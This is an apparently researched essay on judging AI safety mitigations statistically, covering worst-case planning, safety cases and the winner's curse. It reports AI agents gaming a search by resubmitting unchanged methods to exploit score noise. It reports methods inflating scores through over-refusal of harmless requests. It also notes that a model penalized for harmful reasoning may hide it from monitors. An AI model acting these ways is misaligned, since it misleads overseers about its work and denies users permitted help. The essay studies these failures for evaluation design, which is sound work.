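Both the quantile rule and the lower bound require a probability distribution, either for the effect or for the errors. Some planners don't trust any single distribution. Hansen and Sargent worked on a method for such planners, called robust control. The planner starts from her best model and also considers similar models that her data can't easily rule out. She then chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is least bad. In practice, she forecasts with probabilities that give bad outcomes more weight than her best model does.

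This kind of caution can call for stronger action. According to the Banque de France summary, Giannoni (2002) ranked monetary policies by their worst outcomes for inflation and unemployment, and found that aggressive policy had the least bad worst outcome. If the worst case is that a policy instrument is weak, a planner guarding against that case may need to use the instrument more.

The exponential model from the discussion of attenuation shows when this happens if the potency r is either 0.5 or 1.5. The worse case is r = 0.5 at any strength, so a developer who plans for the worst chooses the strength s that minimizes the remaining harm, exp(−0.5s), plus the cost of that strength.

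| Cost of one unit of strength | Best strength if r is known to be 1 | Best strength on average | Best strength for the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original harm | 3.00 | 3.41 | 4.61 |
| 30% of the original harm | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

The possibility that a mitigation is weak is a reason to use much more of it when doing so has few drawbacks. When the drawbacks are large, a weak mitigation doesn't justify accepting many of them, so planning for the worst case means using slightly less of it, as Barlevy had pointed out could happen.

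Attenuation instead limits the average loss over all possible effects. A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities within her set of models and cares only about the most damaging one. In the running example, suppose she considers effects within one standard deviation of her best guess, from 1.7 to 8.4 points. With the squared loss, her best strength is 1.97, which misses the 10-point target by at most 6.6 points in either direction. Brainard's strength of 1.38 has a lower average loss, but leaves 7.6 points of harm if the effect is only 1.7 points.

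The best strength can change abruptly with the set of effects she treats as possible. If she widens the set to two standard deviations, it includes effects below zero, and no strength can then do better in the worst case than leaving the mitigation off. So a developer who calls her policy robust should state which effects she treated as possible. The minimax-regret rule is less likely to lead to doing nothing, because it minimizes worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss.

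A developer who plans for a weak mitigation will always allow less use when setting exposure, but she can end up applying more of the mitigation when setting its strength. The low credit of 0.8 points should therefore not go into the formula for strength. If she used it to work out how to remove 10 points, she would set the strength at 12.3. At her best guess, that is enough to remove over 60 points, when there are only 30 to remove.

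### Who asks for proof

Since 2025, developers and government institutes have increasingly described their standards as a burden of proof. A common form is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

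OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to document safety before continuing any such training run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because it is harder to make rigorous arguments about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

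A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines call for thresholds that would block a run and monitors that miss few misaligned actions. Neither report mentions a numerical confidence level for a safeguard's effect.

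In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines as a large improvement but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry in the post is that a list of known risks may leave out others. A confidence level wouldn't solve this, since it would cover only the listed risks.

The company's formal frameworks also state their standards in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, calls for "appropriate safety margins" when the company judges the remaining risk. It quantifies the harms it covers, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths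 or $1 billion in damage, but its sections on accepting and mitigating risk give no confidence level for a mitigation's effect.

The governance framework is more definite about capabilities. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This resembles the quantile rule, but uses the upper end of the company's beliefs about danger instead of the lower end of its beliefs about protection. For a mitigation, the corresponding margin would be the gap between 5.1 and 0.8 points. If the company published its k, a regulator could question the size of that margin.

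Other developers have used similar language. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which committed the company to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. This commitment puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't specify how certain the developer must be.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates safeguards against misuse as well as models' capabilities. Its paper *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for such evaluations. Its abstract doesn't specify a confidence level. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case based on such evaluations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and outside researchers are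 exploring ways to turn safeguard evaluations into estimates of the remaining risk. A developer would need such an estimate, with its uncertainty, to apply the quantile rule.

Some companies have already delayed work because of these standards. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to validate its safeguards. Later that year, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They favour setting those levels by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, not how well a safeguard works. Their proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the levels.

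### The cost of waiting for proof

Demanding proof can leave people exposed to a hazard that a mitigation would probably have reduced. Suppose the developer in the running example adopted a mitigation only if she was more than 90% sure that its true reduction exceeded the 4 points needed to make it worthwhile. The measured reduction would have to be above 22.4 points. She would adopt only about 1 in 400 mitigations drawn from the record, although 3 in 10 are worth having. Her average regret would be 0.78 points, compared with 0.57 if she used the posterior mean. Rejecting every mitigation without testing it would give an average regret of 0.79, so under the 90% rule she would gain almost nothing from the evaluations.

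In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly argue that holding regulators to too high a standard of evidence leads them to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is already skewed. Some harms are easier to measure than others, companies disclose selectively, and unprecedented harms leave no record. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay action. A developer who finds a filter expensive has the same incentive to ask for proof that it works, and may ask for much less proof when a favourable estimate would let her expand use.

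Yet one of their examples supports a high standard of proof. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. They relied too heavily on favourable evidence, and giving a mitigation little credit guards against that error.

Both arguments can be right if the developer sets one standard for adding a mitigation and another for relying on it. If she adds a filter she has overrated, she takes on its drawbacks and perhaps a small increase in harm, while rejecting a good filter leaves harm in place. She has little reason to treat overrating as nine times worse than underrating here, so she can use the posterior mean. But if she lets more people use the system because of the filter, overrating it causes harm that would not have occurred otherwise, and the nine-to-one ratio applies.

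In the running example, she adopts the mitigation because 5.1 exceeds 4, but limits growth in use to 3 percent because she counts on only 0.8 points. If her best guess is right, total harm falls by about 15 percent. The chance that it rises is 10 percent, compared with 50 percent if she had used 5.1 points for both decisions. The drawback is slower growth in use, which matters more for a medical assistant than for a toy.

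Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between rules that limit what developers may do with their systems and rules about process, such as registering a model or reporting incidents. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but consider it a reason to introduce process rules, which cost less and produce evidence. For the same reason, a mitigation that produces evidence, such as a monitor that logs suspicious behavior, should need less evidence of effectiveness before it is adopted. She can adopt such a monitor while its effect is still doubtful and use its logs to decide how far to rely on it.

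OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a policy close to this. The company trains its models to behave as intended but says it cannot yet fully rely on this training to prevent harm. During research, it therefore depends heavily on sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and monitoring. As a model gains wider access, the company has to rely more on the model's trained behavior and other controls, and the model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

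A low bar for adding a mitigation is harder to justify when the mitigation can damage another one. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines would stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read it. A developer who penalized harmful reasoning might see it disappear from the test results and conclude that she had found a mitigation with few drawbacks, when the model had only stopped writing it down. Before adopting a measure like this, she should count the possible loss of the monitor among its drawbacks, which could add up to far more than 4 points.

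## How exaggerated the effects that get acted on are

In the running example, the developer used the record of past mitigations to cut her estimate from 12 points to 5.1, a reduction of 57 percent. That record is invented, so it can't show whether real results should be reduced that much. The most direct evidence comes from studies that measured an improvement twice, first on the tests that guided the choice and then on new ones.

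### Safety training methods found by AI agents

Chen and colleagues' search for training methods is the only study discussed here that concerns safety. It covered ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed between 44 and 221 methods, trained a small model with each for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed.

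The best method for each failure closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap. Each also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark (one that played no part in the search), so the gains were not all luck. Chen and colleagues show the held-out gains only as bars in a chart, but they give figures for a further test, Petri, on two of the failures. In Petri, one AI system holds open-ended conversations with the model and rates its worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. They ran it 100 times on each of four methods from different places in the ranking.

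| Model | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method against deception closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks used to select it. In the conversations, it lowered the rating by 1.8 points out of a possible 6.5, or 28 percent. For prompt injection, the figures are 79 percent on the benchmarks and 86 percent in the conversations. The comparison is rough because ratings and benchmark scores are on different scales, but it suggests reducing the benchmark estimate by about two thirds for deception and not at all for prompt injection.

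The method that ranked first against deception was also no safer in conversation than the one ranked near the middle (5.65 ± 0.61 versus 5.42 ± 0.64, 95% intervals). Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to show whether the benefit of a higher benchmark score levels off.

Chance in the test questions probably explains only a small part of the discount for deception. The benchmarks average about 200 questions each. If the original model gets half of them right, a score over three benchmarks has a standard error of about 2 points, or 4 percent of the gap. The best of 150 equally good methods would then appear to close about an extra 11 percent of the gap by chance. The rest of the discount more likely arose because the methods suited those benchmarks better than open conversation.

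Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 69 percent on the study's held-out benchmark, but it closed only 2 percent on another and made the model worse on a fourth. A developer who checked only the held-out benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the method worked against prompt injection in general.

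In the second experiment, three groups of eight agents each optimized a different jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69, 24 or 79 percent of the gap, depending on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues then tested each group's winner on three benchmarks it had not seen, and the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who optimizes one benchmark should therefore expect almost none of the measured gain to carry over to others.

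A mitigation also looks better than it is when nobody measures its drawbacks. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, the methods that refused too many harmless requests closed 80 and 95 percent of the gap, while the methods that passed the refusal check closed 29 and 43 percent. Without that check, the agents would have been rewarded for refusing more.

All ten winning methods passed the checks that Chen and colleagues ran on general ability, even though all ten made the model worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because, with 200 test prompts, the check can detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

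Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. One of these reruns reached the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, but none came first. A human team that repeats a disappointing evaluation until the result improves creates the same bias, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating.

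### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect of luck much more precisely, though for accuracy on ordinary tasks instead of safety. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests, and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions and adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a selection set, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang then scored the final version on 600 held-out questions.

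In the main study, whose design was fixed in advance, the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on question sorting, where the smallest model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it brought no clear improvement on mathematics.

Hu and Tang also tested a newer model and GEPA, a published program for improving prompts. The newer model started from an instruction that already worked well, and GEPA started from a simple one.

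| System and task | Selection questions | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting instruction, question sorting | 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| Good starting instruction, question sorting | 256 | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Good starting instruction, bank requests | 16 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Good starting instruction, bank requests | 256 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |
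| GEPA, question sorting | 16 | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| GEPA, bank requests | 16 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |

These are averages over only four or five runs each, but the pattern is plausible. GEPA produced a large real improvement in question sorting, so half of its reported gain held up. Where there was little room for improvement, almost all of the gain measured on the small selection set was luck. A company that already has several good filters has little room left to improve, so it should be more suspicious of a 12-point gain than a company installing its first filter.

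Hu and Tang tested whether theory could have predicted the exaggeration. In the notation used for shrinkage, the best of K equally precise estimates exceeds its true value on average by

(1 − w) × √(τ² + σ²) × κ,

where κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for four draws, 1.54 for ten). For ten mitigations from the running example this gives 7.7 points, the gap found earlier between the winner's estimate and its true effect. Hu and Tang's own prediction also allows for the fact that the model adopted a new version only if it scored higher. They took the prior from separate pilot runs.

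For changes adopted in the first round, the observed exaggeration averaged 9.1 points with 16 questions, against a predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 questions, against a predicted 3.8. The predictions were less accurate in some settings. For bank requests, the observed exaggeration was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0, though the average for each setting is based on only four to six changes. These results support the advocates of shrinkage on the size of the average discount, but they give less reason to trust the discount for any one mitigation.

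### Better estimates without better choices

In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinkage did not clearly improve the choices themselves. At 16 questions, runs that adopted a change only if its posterior mean was positive ended 2.1 points below runs that adopted whatever scored higher (95% interval: from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above). Requiring the winner on one half of the questions to win again on the other half left the result 1.6 points lower, which could be chance. Requiring statistical significance lowered the result much more on question sorting, by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another.

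A possible explanation is that the model kept reusing the same questions. The current instruction was chosen partly because of luck on those questions, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. This already raises the bar for adoption, and a developer who raises it further may reject too many real improvements. Hu and Tang suggest this mechanism but don't claim to have shown that it caused their result. A poor prior may also have contributed, since the posterior-mean rule did worst on mathematics, where the prior came from a single pilot run.

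The calibrated bars did improve single decisions on fresh questions, where nothing had inflated the current version's score. A developer deciding once whether to adopt a filter is closer to that case. A team that adjusts a filter every week against the same test set is closer to the full runs, and should be more careful about adding a correction to its adoption rule.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains why a correction can improve an estimate without improving a choice. Suppose filter A truly removes 5 points and filter B removes 6, but the tests show 12 for A and 9 for B. The developer picks A and overestimates it by 7 points, though her regret is only the 1 point she loses by not picking B. Subtracting 7 points from both estimates would correct the figure for A, but she would still pick A.

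In simulations with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that the raw estimate was the best guide to choosing whenever the treatments really differed. It was also the best estimate of the winner's value when the difference was large, but when the treatments were similar, it was better to choose on one part of the data and estimate on another. They also warn that corrections often make an estimate noisier, which can leave a decision-maker unable to tell whether a new treatment is worth its cost.

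The discount therefore matters less for choosing among equally well-tested mitigations than for deciding whether to adopt the one that tested best and how much extra use to allow.

### Leaderboards

On a leaderboard, many systems compete on a test with more questions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how far the top score exceeds the leader's true ability on 14 AI benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew a smaller sample of its tasks, ranked the models on that sample, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over 5,000 samples and scaled it down, because scores on a smaller sample are noisier than scores on the full benchmark.

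The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on half the benchmarks. The largest estimate came from a benchmark with only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked leaders on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The leaders' scores fell by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced that error to 0.73 points.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowers the leaders' score from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. This hardly changes a rough estimate of how good the leaders are, but it is large compared with the improvements between them. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated exaggeration. Similarly, a developer may have a good estimate of how often her model gives harmful answers and a poor one of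 how much the latest change helped. Halving the exaggeration takes about four times as many tasks.

Xu and colleagues correct only for luck in which tasks a benchmark contains. If a developer tuned a model to the benchmark, or the benchmark's answers had leaked into the training data, the score would be inflated by more than their correction removes.

### Product tests, clinical trials and nudges

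Internet companies normally launch the changes that scored well in their A/B tests, so the measured gains of those changes add up to more than the real total gain. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) says that Lee and Shen proposed an estimator in 2018 that corrects this total but doesn't give a corrected figure for each change.

The same calculation can be made for mitigations drawn from the invented record in the running example. If the developer adopts every mitigation whose measured reduction exceeds some bar, the averages among those she adopts are

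measured reduction = m + Sλ, true reduction = m + wSλ,

where S = √(τ² + σ²) = 7.2 points, and λ is the average height of the adopted results above m, in units of S.

| Adoption rule | Bar | Average measured reduction | Average true reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical success | 4 points | 9.1 points | 4.2 points | 2.2 |
| Posterior mean | 8.5 points | 12.4 points | 5.2 points | 2.4 |
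| One-sided 5% test | 13.9 points | 16.9 points | 6.6 points | 2.6 |

A stricter threshold for acting on an estimate selects better mitigations, but their estimated effects are more exaggerated. A regulator who requires statistical significance should therefore not assume that the estimates that pass are more accurate.

This also matters for clinical trials and for nudges, which are small changes in how officials present a choice, such as a reminder letter. Both fields have far more experiments than AI safety, but journals tend to favor significant results, so the published effects have been selected in a similar way. How much this exaggerates them depends on a study's power, or its chance of detecting the true effect. Among results that pass the usual two-sided 5 percent test in the right direction, the average estimate is 1.13 times the true effect at 80 percent power, 1.4 times at 52 percent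 and 2.5 times at 17 percent. A developer who doesn't know the power of the studies can't use either field to decide how much to discount an estimate.

Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a form of shrinkage for A/B tests that leaves large results mostly intact. Instead of one prior variance τ² for every test, they use

[(x − m)² + τ²] / 4,

so a result x far from the prior mean m gets a wider prior. In practice they set m to zero. With the running example's mean of 2, the variance for a 12-point result is 29 instead of 16, and the credit rises from 5.1 to 6.5 points. A 27-point result gets a credit of 22.4, more than the 17.9 it got under the fat-tailed prior. The rule shrinks results within about 7 points of the mean more than the standard formula does.

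Mudd and colleagues report that their method beat other methods in simulations and on data from two of Meta's business units. A safety developer has less reason to trust extreme results, because a broken judge can also produce them.

They also point out that a posterior mean needs no correction for selection if a company tests many different changes once each and estimates the effects of those it launched, but does need one if the company tests one change several times and uses only the tests that the change passed. A regulator should therefore ask how many times a developer evaluated the submitted mitigation, as well as how many alternatives the developer tried.

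### Held-out evaluations

A held-out evaluation removes the selection bias without requiring a prior. After choosing a mitigation, the developer compares the original system with the chosen one on questions she didn't use to choose. Any luck that helped the mitigation get chosen doesn't carry over to the new questions.

Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each run on 64 fresh questions, which added only a tenth to the number of evaluations in a run with 16 selection questions. Using the fresh scores removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But that error was still as large as a typical gain, and they estimated that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

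The developer still has to shrink a noisy held-out result. Suppose she runs four new evaluations after choosing the mitigation in the running example, and they show a reduction of 5 points, again with a standard error of 6. Combining this with the earlier 12 points and the prior gives

(2/16 + 12/36 + 5/36) / (1/16 + 1/36 + 1/36) = 5.1 points.

The credit she gives the mitigation doesn't change, because the new result almost exactly matches her shrunken estimate. The remaining standard deviation falls from 3.3 to 2.9 points. If she had discarded the first result and taken the second at face value, she would have reached nearly the same figure, but only by luck, because another four evaluations could easily have shown 11 points or −1.

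Holding evaluations back also makes the choice less reliable. If a developer tests ten mitigations from the record with four evaluations each and uses all four to choose, the winner's true effect averages 5.4 points. If she chooses with two and keeps two for checking, it averages 4.6. She does better to use all the data for the choice if she trusts her prior and shrinks the winner's estimate toward it. But the loss of 0.8 points may be worth accepting if a regulator doesn't trust her prior, because the held-back evaluations give an estimate that doesn't depend on her beliefs.

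A test is no longer held out once its results influence a choice. Chen and colleagues used scores on the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test on Petri, so they treat Petri as the real test because they didn't use its results to select anything. A company that tries one mitigation after another on the same private test set will gradually lose it as a held-out test for the same reason.

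The developer can use fresh questions from the same benchmark to check whether a result was luck, but not whether the method works only on that benchmark. That requires testing on different benchmarks, and the prompt-injection experiment shows that one other benchmark may not be enough. Even several can mislead her if they share a source of error, such as the same judge.

### Choosing a discount

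Chen and colleagues' results support a discount of between zero and two thirds when a developer has optimized several benchmarks together, and a nearly total discount when she has optimized only one. In Hu and Tang's table, the discount is at least half with 16 selection questions and between a fifth and a half with 256. Together, these ranges cover almost any discount, including the running example's 57 percent.

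The discounts vary so much because they depend on the noise in the tests, how much the options really differ, and how many options there were. If the developer's standard error were 3 points instead of 6, the same record would justify a credit of 8.4 points, a discount of only 30 percent. A discount copied from Hu and Tang would reflect the noise of a 16-question test rather than the noise in the developer's own tests.

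There are other reasons for caution. A jailbreak filter faces attackers who adapt to a new instruction, but question sorting does not. The models in Chen and colleagues' main experiments had at most seven billion parameters, far fewer than the most advanced systems are thought to have. None of these studies measured harm in deployment, so effects could shrink more between testing and real use than the studies found.

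A developer can instead measure the discount for her own mitigations. For each one, she records the estimate that led her to choose it and the result of a later held-out evaluation, and fits a straight line that predicts the second from the first. If the errors in the two are independent, the line is

expected held-out result = m + w(x − m),

which is the shrinkage formula. Its slope is the weight that her estimates deserve. Noise in the held-out results makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. She can even fit the line using only the mitigations she adopted, as long as the relationship is straight, because she selected them by the estimate on which the prediction is based. With a dozen mitigations the slope would still be rough, but it would reflect her own tests, her own models and the kinds of mitigation she actually uses.

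## When there are only a few evaluations

In the running example, each evaluation has a known error of 12 points. A real developer would have to estimate this error from the spread of her results, and four results are too few to do that well.

### Estimating the spread from four results

Suppose the four evaluations showed reductions of −2, 8, 16 and 26 points. Their average is 12 and their standard deviation is about 12. If results follow a bell curve, then three times the measured variance divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (the number of results minus one). This quantity lies between 0.216 and 9.35 in 95% of samples, so the 95% interval for the true variance runs from 3/9.35 = 0.3 to 3/0.216 = 14 times the measured variance. The corresponding interval for the standard deviation is about 7 to 45 points.

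The interval for the effect has to allow for uncertainty in the standard error. If the standard error were known, the usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval of 12 ± 12 points. When it is estimated from four results, Student's t distribution gives a multiplier of 3.18 and the interval is 12 ± 19, so the mitigation might remove as many as 31 points or add as many as 7. With only two evaluations and the same measured spread, the interval would be 12 ± 108, and with one evaluation the spread can't be estimated.

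The developer's estimate of the mitigation's effect also falls. If she combines the prior from past mitigations with four results whose error she has to estimate, she expects a reduction of 4.5 points instead of 5.1, and the remaining standard deviation rises from 3.3 to 3.7. Because the noise may be larger than it looks, a good average could more easily be due to noise. She still adopts the mitigation, but the decision is close.

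### Averaging evaluations of different sizes

Medical researchers often have to combine a handful of studies, and they usually do it with a random-effects model. This model assumes that studies differ for real reasons as well as by chance. Let xᵢ be the result of evaluation i, sᵢ its sampling error, and b the standard deviation of the real differences between evaluations. The combined estimate is a weighted average of the xᵢ, with weights

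wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + b²).

The largest evaluation dominates when b is zero, but all evaluations count almost equally when b is large, because even a large evaluation tests the mitigation in only one way.

Whether to adopt a mitigation can depend on b. Suppose an evaluation with 3,600 prompts shows a reduction of 3 points, with a sampling error of 1, and two evaluations of 400 prompts both show a reduction of 6 points, each with a sampling error of 3. These results are so close that the usual estimate of b is zero. The large evaluation then gets 82 percent of the weight, and the average is 3.5 points, which is too low to justify adoption. But the 95% interval for b extends to about 10 points. If b is 10, the large evaluation gets 35 percent of the weight and the average is 4.9 points, which is high enough to justify it.

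Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, describe three studies of a gene variant in children with arthritis. The estimated variance between the studies was zero under three different methods, but its 95% interval extended to a level at which real differences between the studies would account for 90 percent of the total variation.

The standard interval ignores this uncertainty. The Hartung-Knapp correction makes two changes. It replaces 1.96 with the t multiplier for k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of evaluations, and it multiplies the standard error by √q, where

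q = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − average)² / (k − 1).

This factor is large when the results scatter more than the weights imply. If the results agree closely, q can be very small and the interval misleadingly short, so a modified version sets q to 1 whenever it would otherwise be smaller. In the three-evaluation example, the standard interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3 points, the corrected one from 0.0 to 7.1, and the modified one from −0.3 to 7.4. For four evaluations of equal size, the correction gives the 12 ± 19 found above.

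In *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) measured the benefit by simulating trials of treatments that had no effect on average. A method that works should find a significant effect 5 percent of the time. The table gives the highest rates they found for continuous outcomes when the true effect differed between trials.

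| Number of trials | Standard method | Hartung-Knapp |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.1% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 9.9% |

The corrected rates stayed near 5 percent when all trials were the same size, and reached about 10 percent when one was ten times larger than the others. IntHout and colleagues also reanalysed 689 sets of medical trials, and a quarter of the findings that were significant under the standard method were not significant after the correction. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, consider the correction a suitable replacement for the standard method but advise reporting the standard results as well, as a check.

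A correction can only account for uncertainty about the spread. To reduce that uncertainty, the developer needs information from outside the four results, and Röver, Knapp and Friede suggest that this may be the way forward. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) discusses deliberately vague priors for b. Even a vague prior would help here, because a spread of 45 points between evaluations is hardly credible when only 30 percent of answers were harmful to begin with.

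Earlier evaluations can supply a more definite prior. Suppose two past mitigations each went through four evaluations. Each set adds 3 degrees of freedom to the current 3, for a total of 9. If the past results had the same 12-point spread, the interval narrows from 12 ± 19 to 12 ± 14. If their spread was 20 points, the interval is 12 ± 20, and if their spread was 8 points, the interval is 12 ± 11. This assumes that evaluations of different mitigations scatter by similar amounts, which is more plausible for two filters than for a filter and a change in training.

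### How much the answer depends on the prior

With so few results, the prior for the effect itself also matters a lot. Suppose two colleagues disagree with the record of past mitigations. One is a skeptic who expects such measures to have no effect on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The other is an optimist who expects 8 points, with a standard deviation of 6. If we again treat the 12-point error of each evaluation as known, and the average result stayed at 12 points, the effect each would credit to the mitigation would change as follows with more evaluations.

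| Number of evaluations | Skeptic | Record of past mitigations | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| 64 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.8 |

Four evaluations narrow the disagreement between the skeptic and the optimist only slightly, from 8 points to 7.6. The skeptic rejects the mitigation and the optimist adopts it. If they had to hold total harm constant, the skeptic would let use grow by 9 percent and the optimist by 50 percent. It would take nine evaluations for both to favor adoption, and far more for them to agree on how much use to allow.

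A developer with four evaluations should publish the credit she gives the mitigation under several priors, including one chosen by someone who doubts that it works. If she publishes a single figure, readers can't tell how much of it comes from the tests rather than from her prior.

### Few evaluations and few prompts

Adding prompts reduces only the sampling error. The variance of the average of k equally large evaluations is

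(b² + s²)/k.

In the running example, s is about 3 points, so b must be about 11.6 for the total error to be 12. If the developer used 4,000 prompts per evaluation instead of 400, the standard error of the average would fall from 6.0 to 5.8 points. Adding a fifth evaluation with 400 prompts instead would reduce it to 5.4.

The same thing happens inside a single benchmark when many questions come from a few sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark made by filling templates with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained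 the right score only 51 percent of the time.

Qiu also tested whether outside data could make up for too few sources. Coverage rose to 85 percent when Qiu estimated the differences between templates from the ten templates in the set, and to between 93 and 98 percent with an estimate from other questions. On a programming benchmark, the results of ten earlier systems predicted how much concentrating the tasks would widen the error for a typical new system, usually to within 3 percent. These were tests of ability, but a developer who keeps the results of past safety evaluations could use them in the same way.

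A separate problem is that the usual formula for a confidence interval relies on a bell-curve approximation that fails when there are few prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score 92.5 percent of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller samples. If a model gives no harmful answers to 20 prompts, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though it were certain that the model never gives harmful answers.

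Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After 20 clean answers, both give an upper limit of about 16 percent. They chose a uniform prior so that the data would determine the result, but it is pessimistic for a harm that everyone expects to be rare.

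Later work supports the Wilson interval but not all of Bowyer and colleagues' other advice. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. For two systems tested on the same prompts, an adjusted formula by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. If a mitigation fixes 14 of 100 answers and spoils 2, the formula adds 1 to each of those counts and 2 to the total, which gives an interval of about 4 to 20 percentage points for the improvement.

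At these sizes, Arawjo also strongly advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results. They were too narrow in almost every setting. The software that accompanies the paper reports no statistics below 15 items, a limit based partly on judgment.

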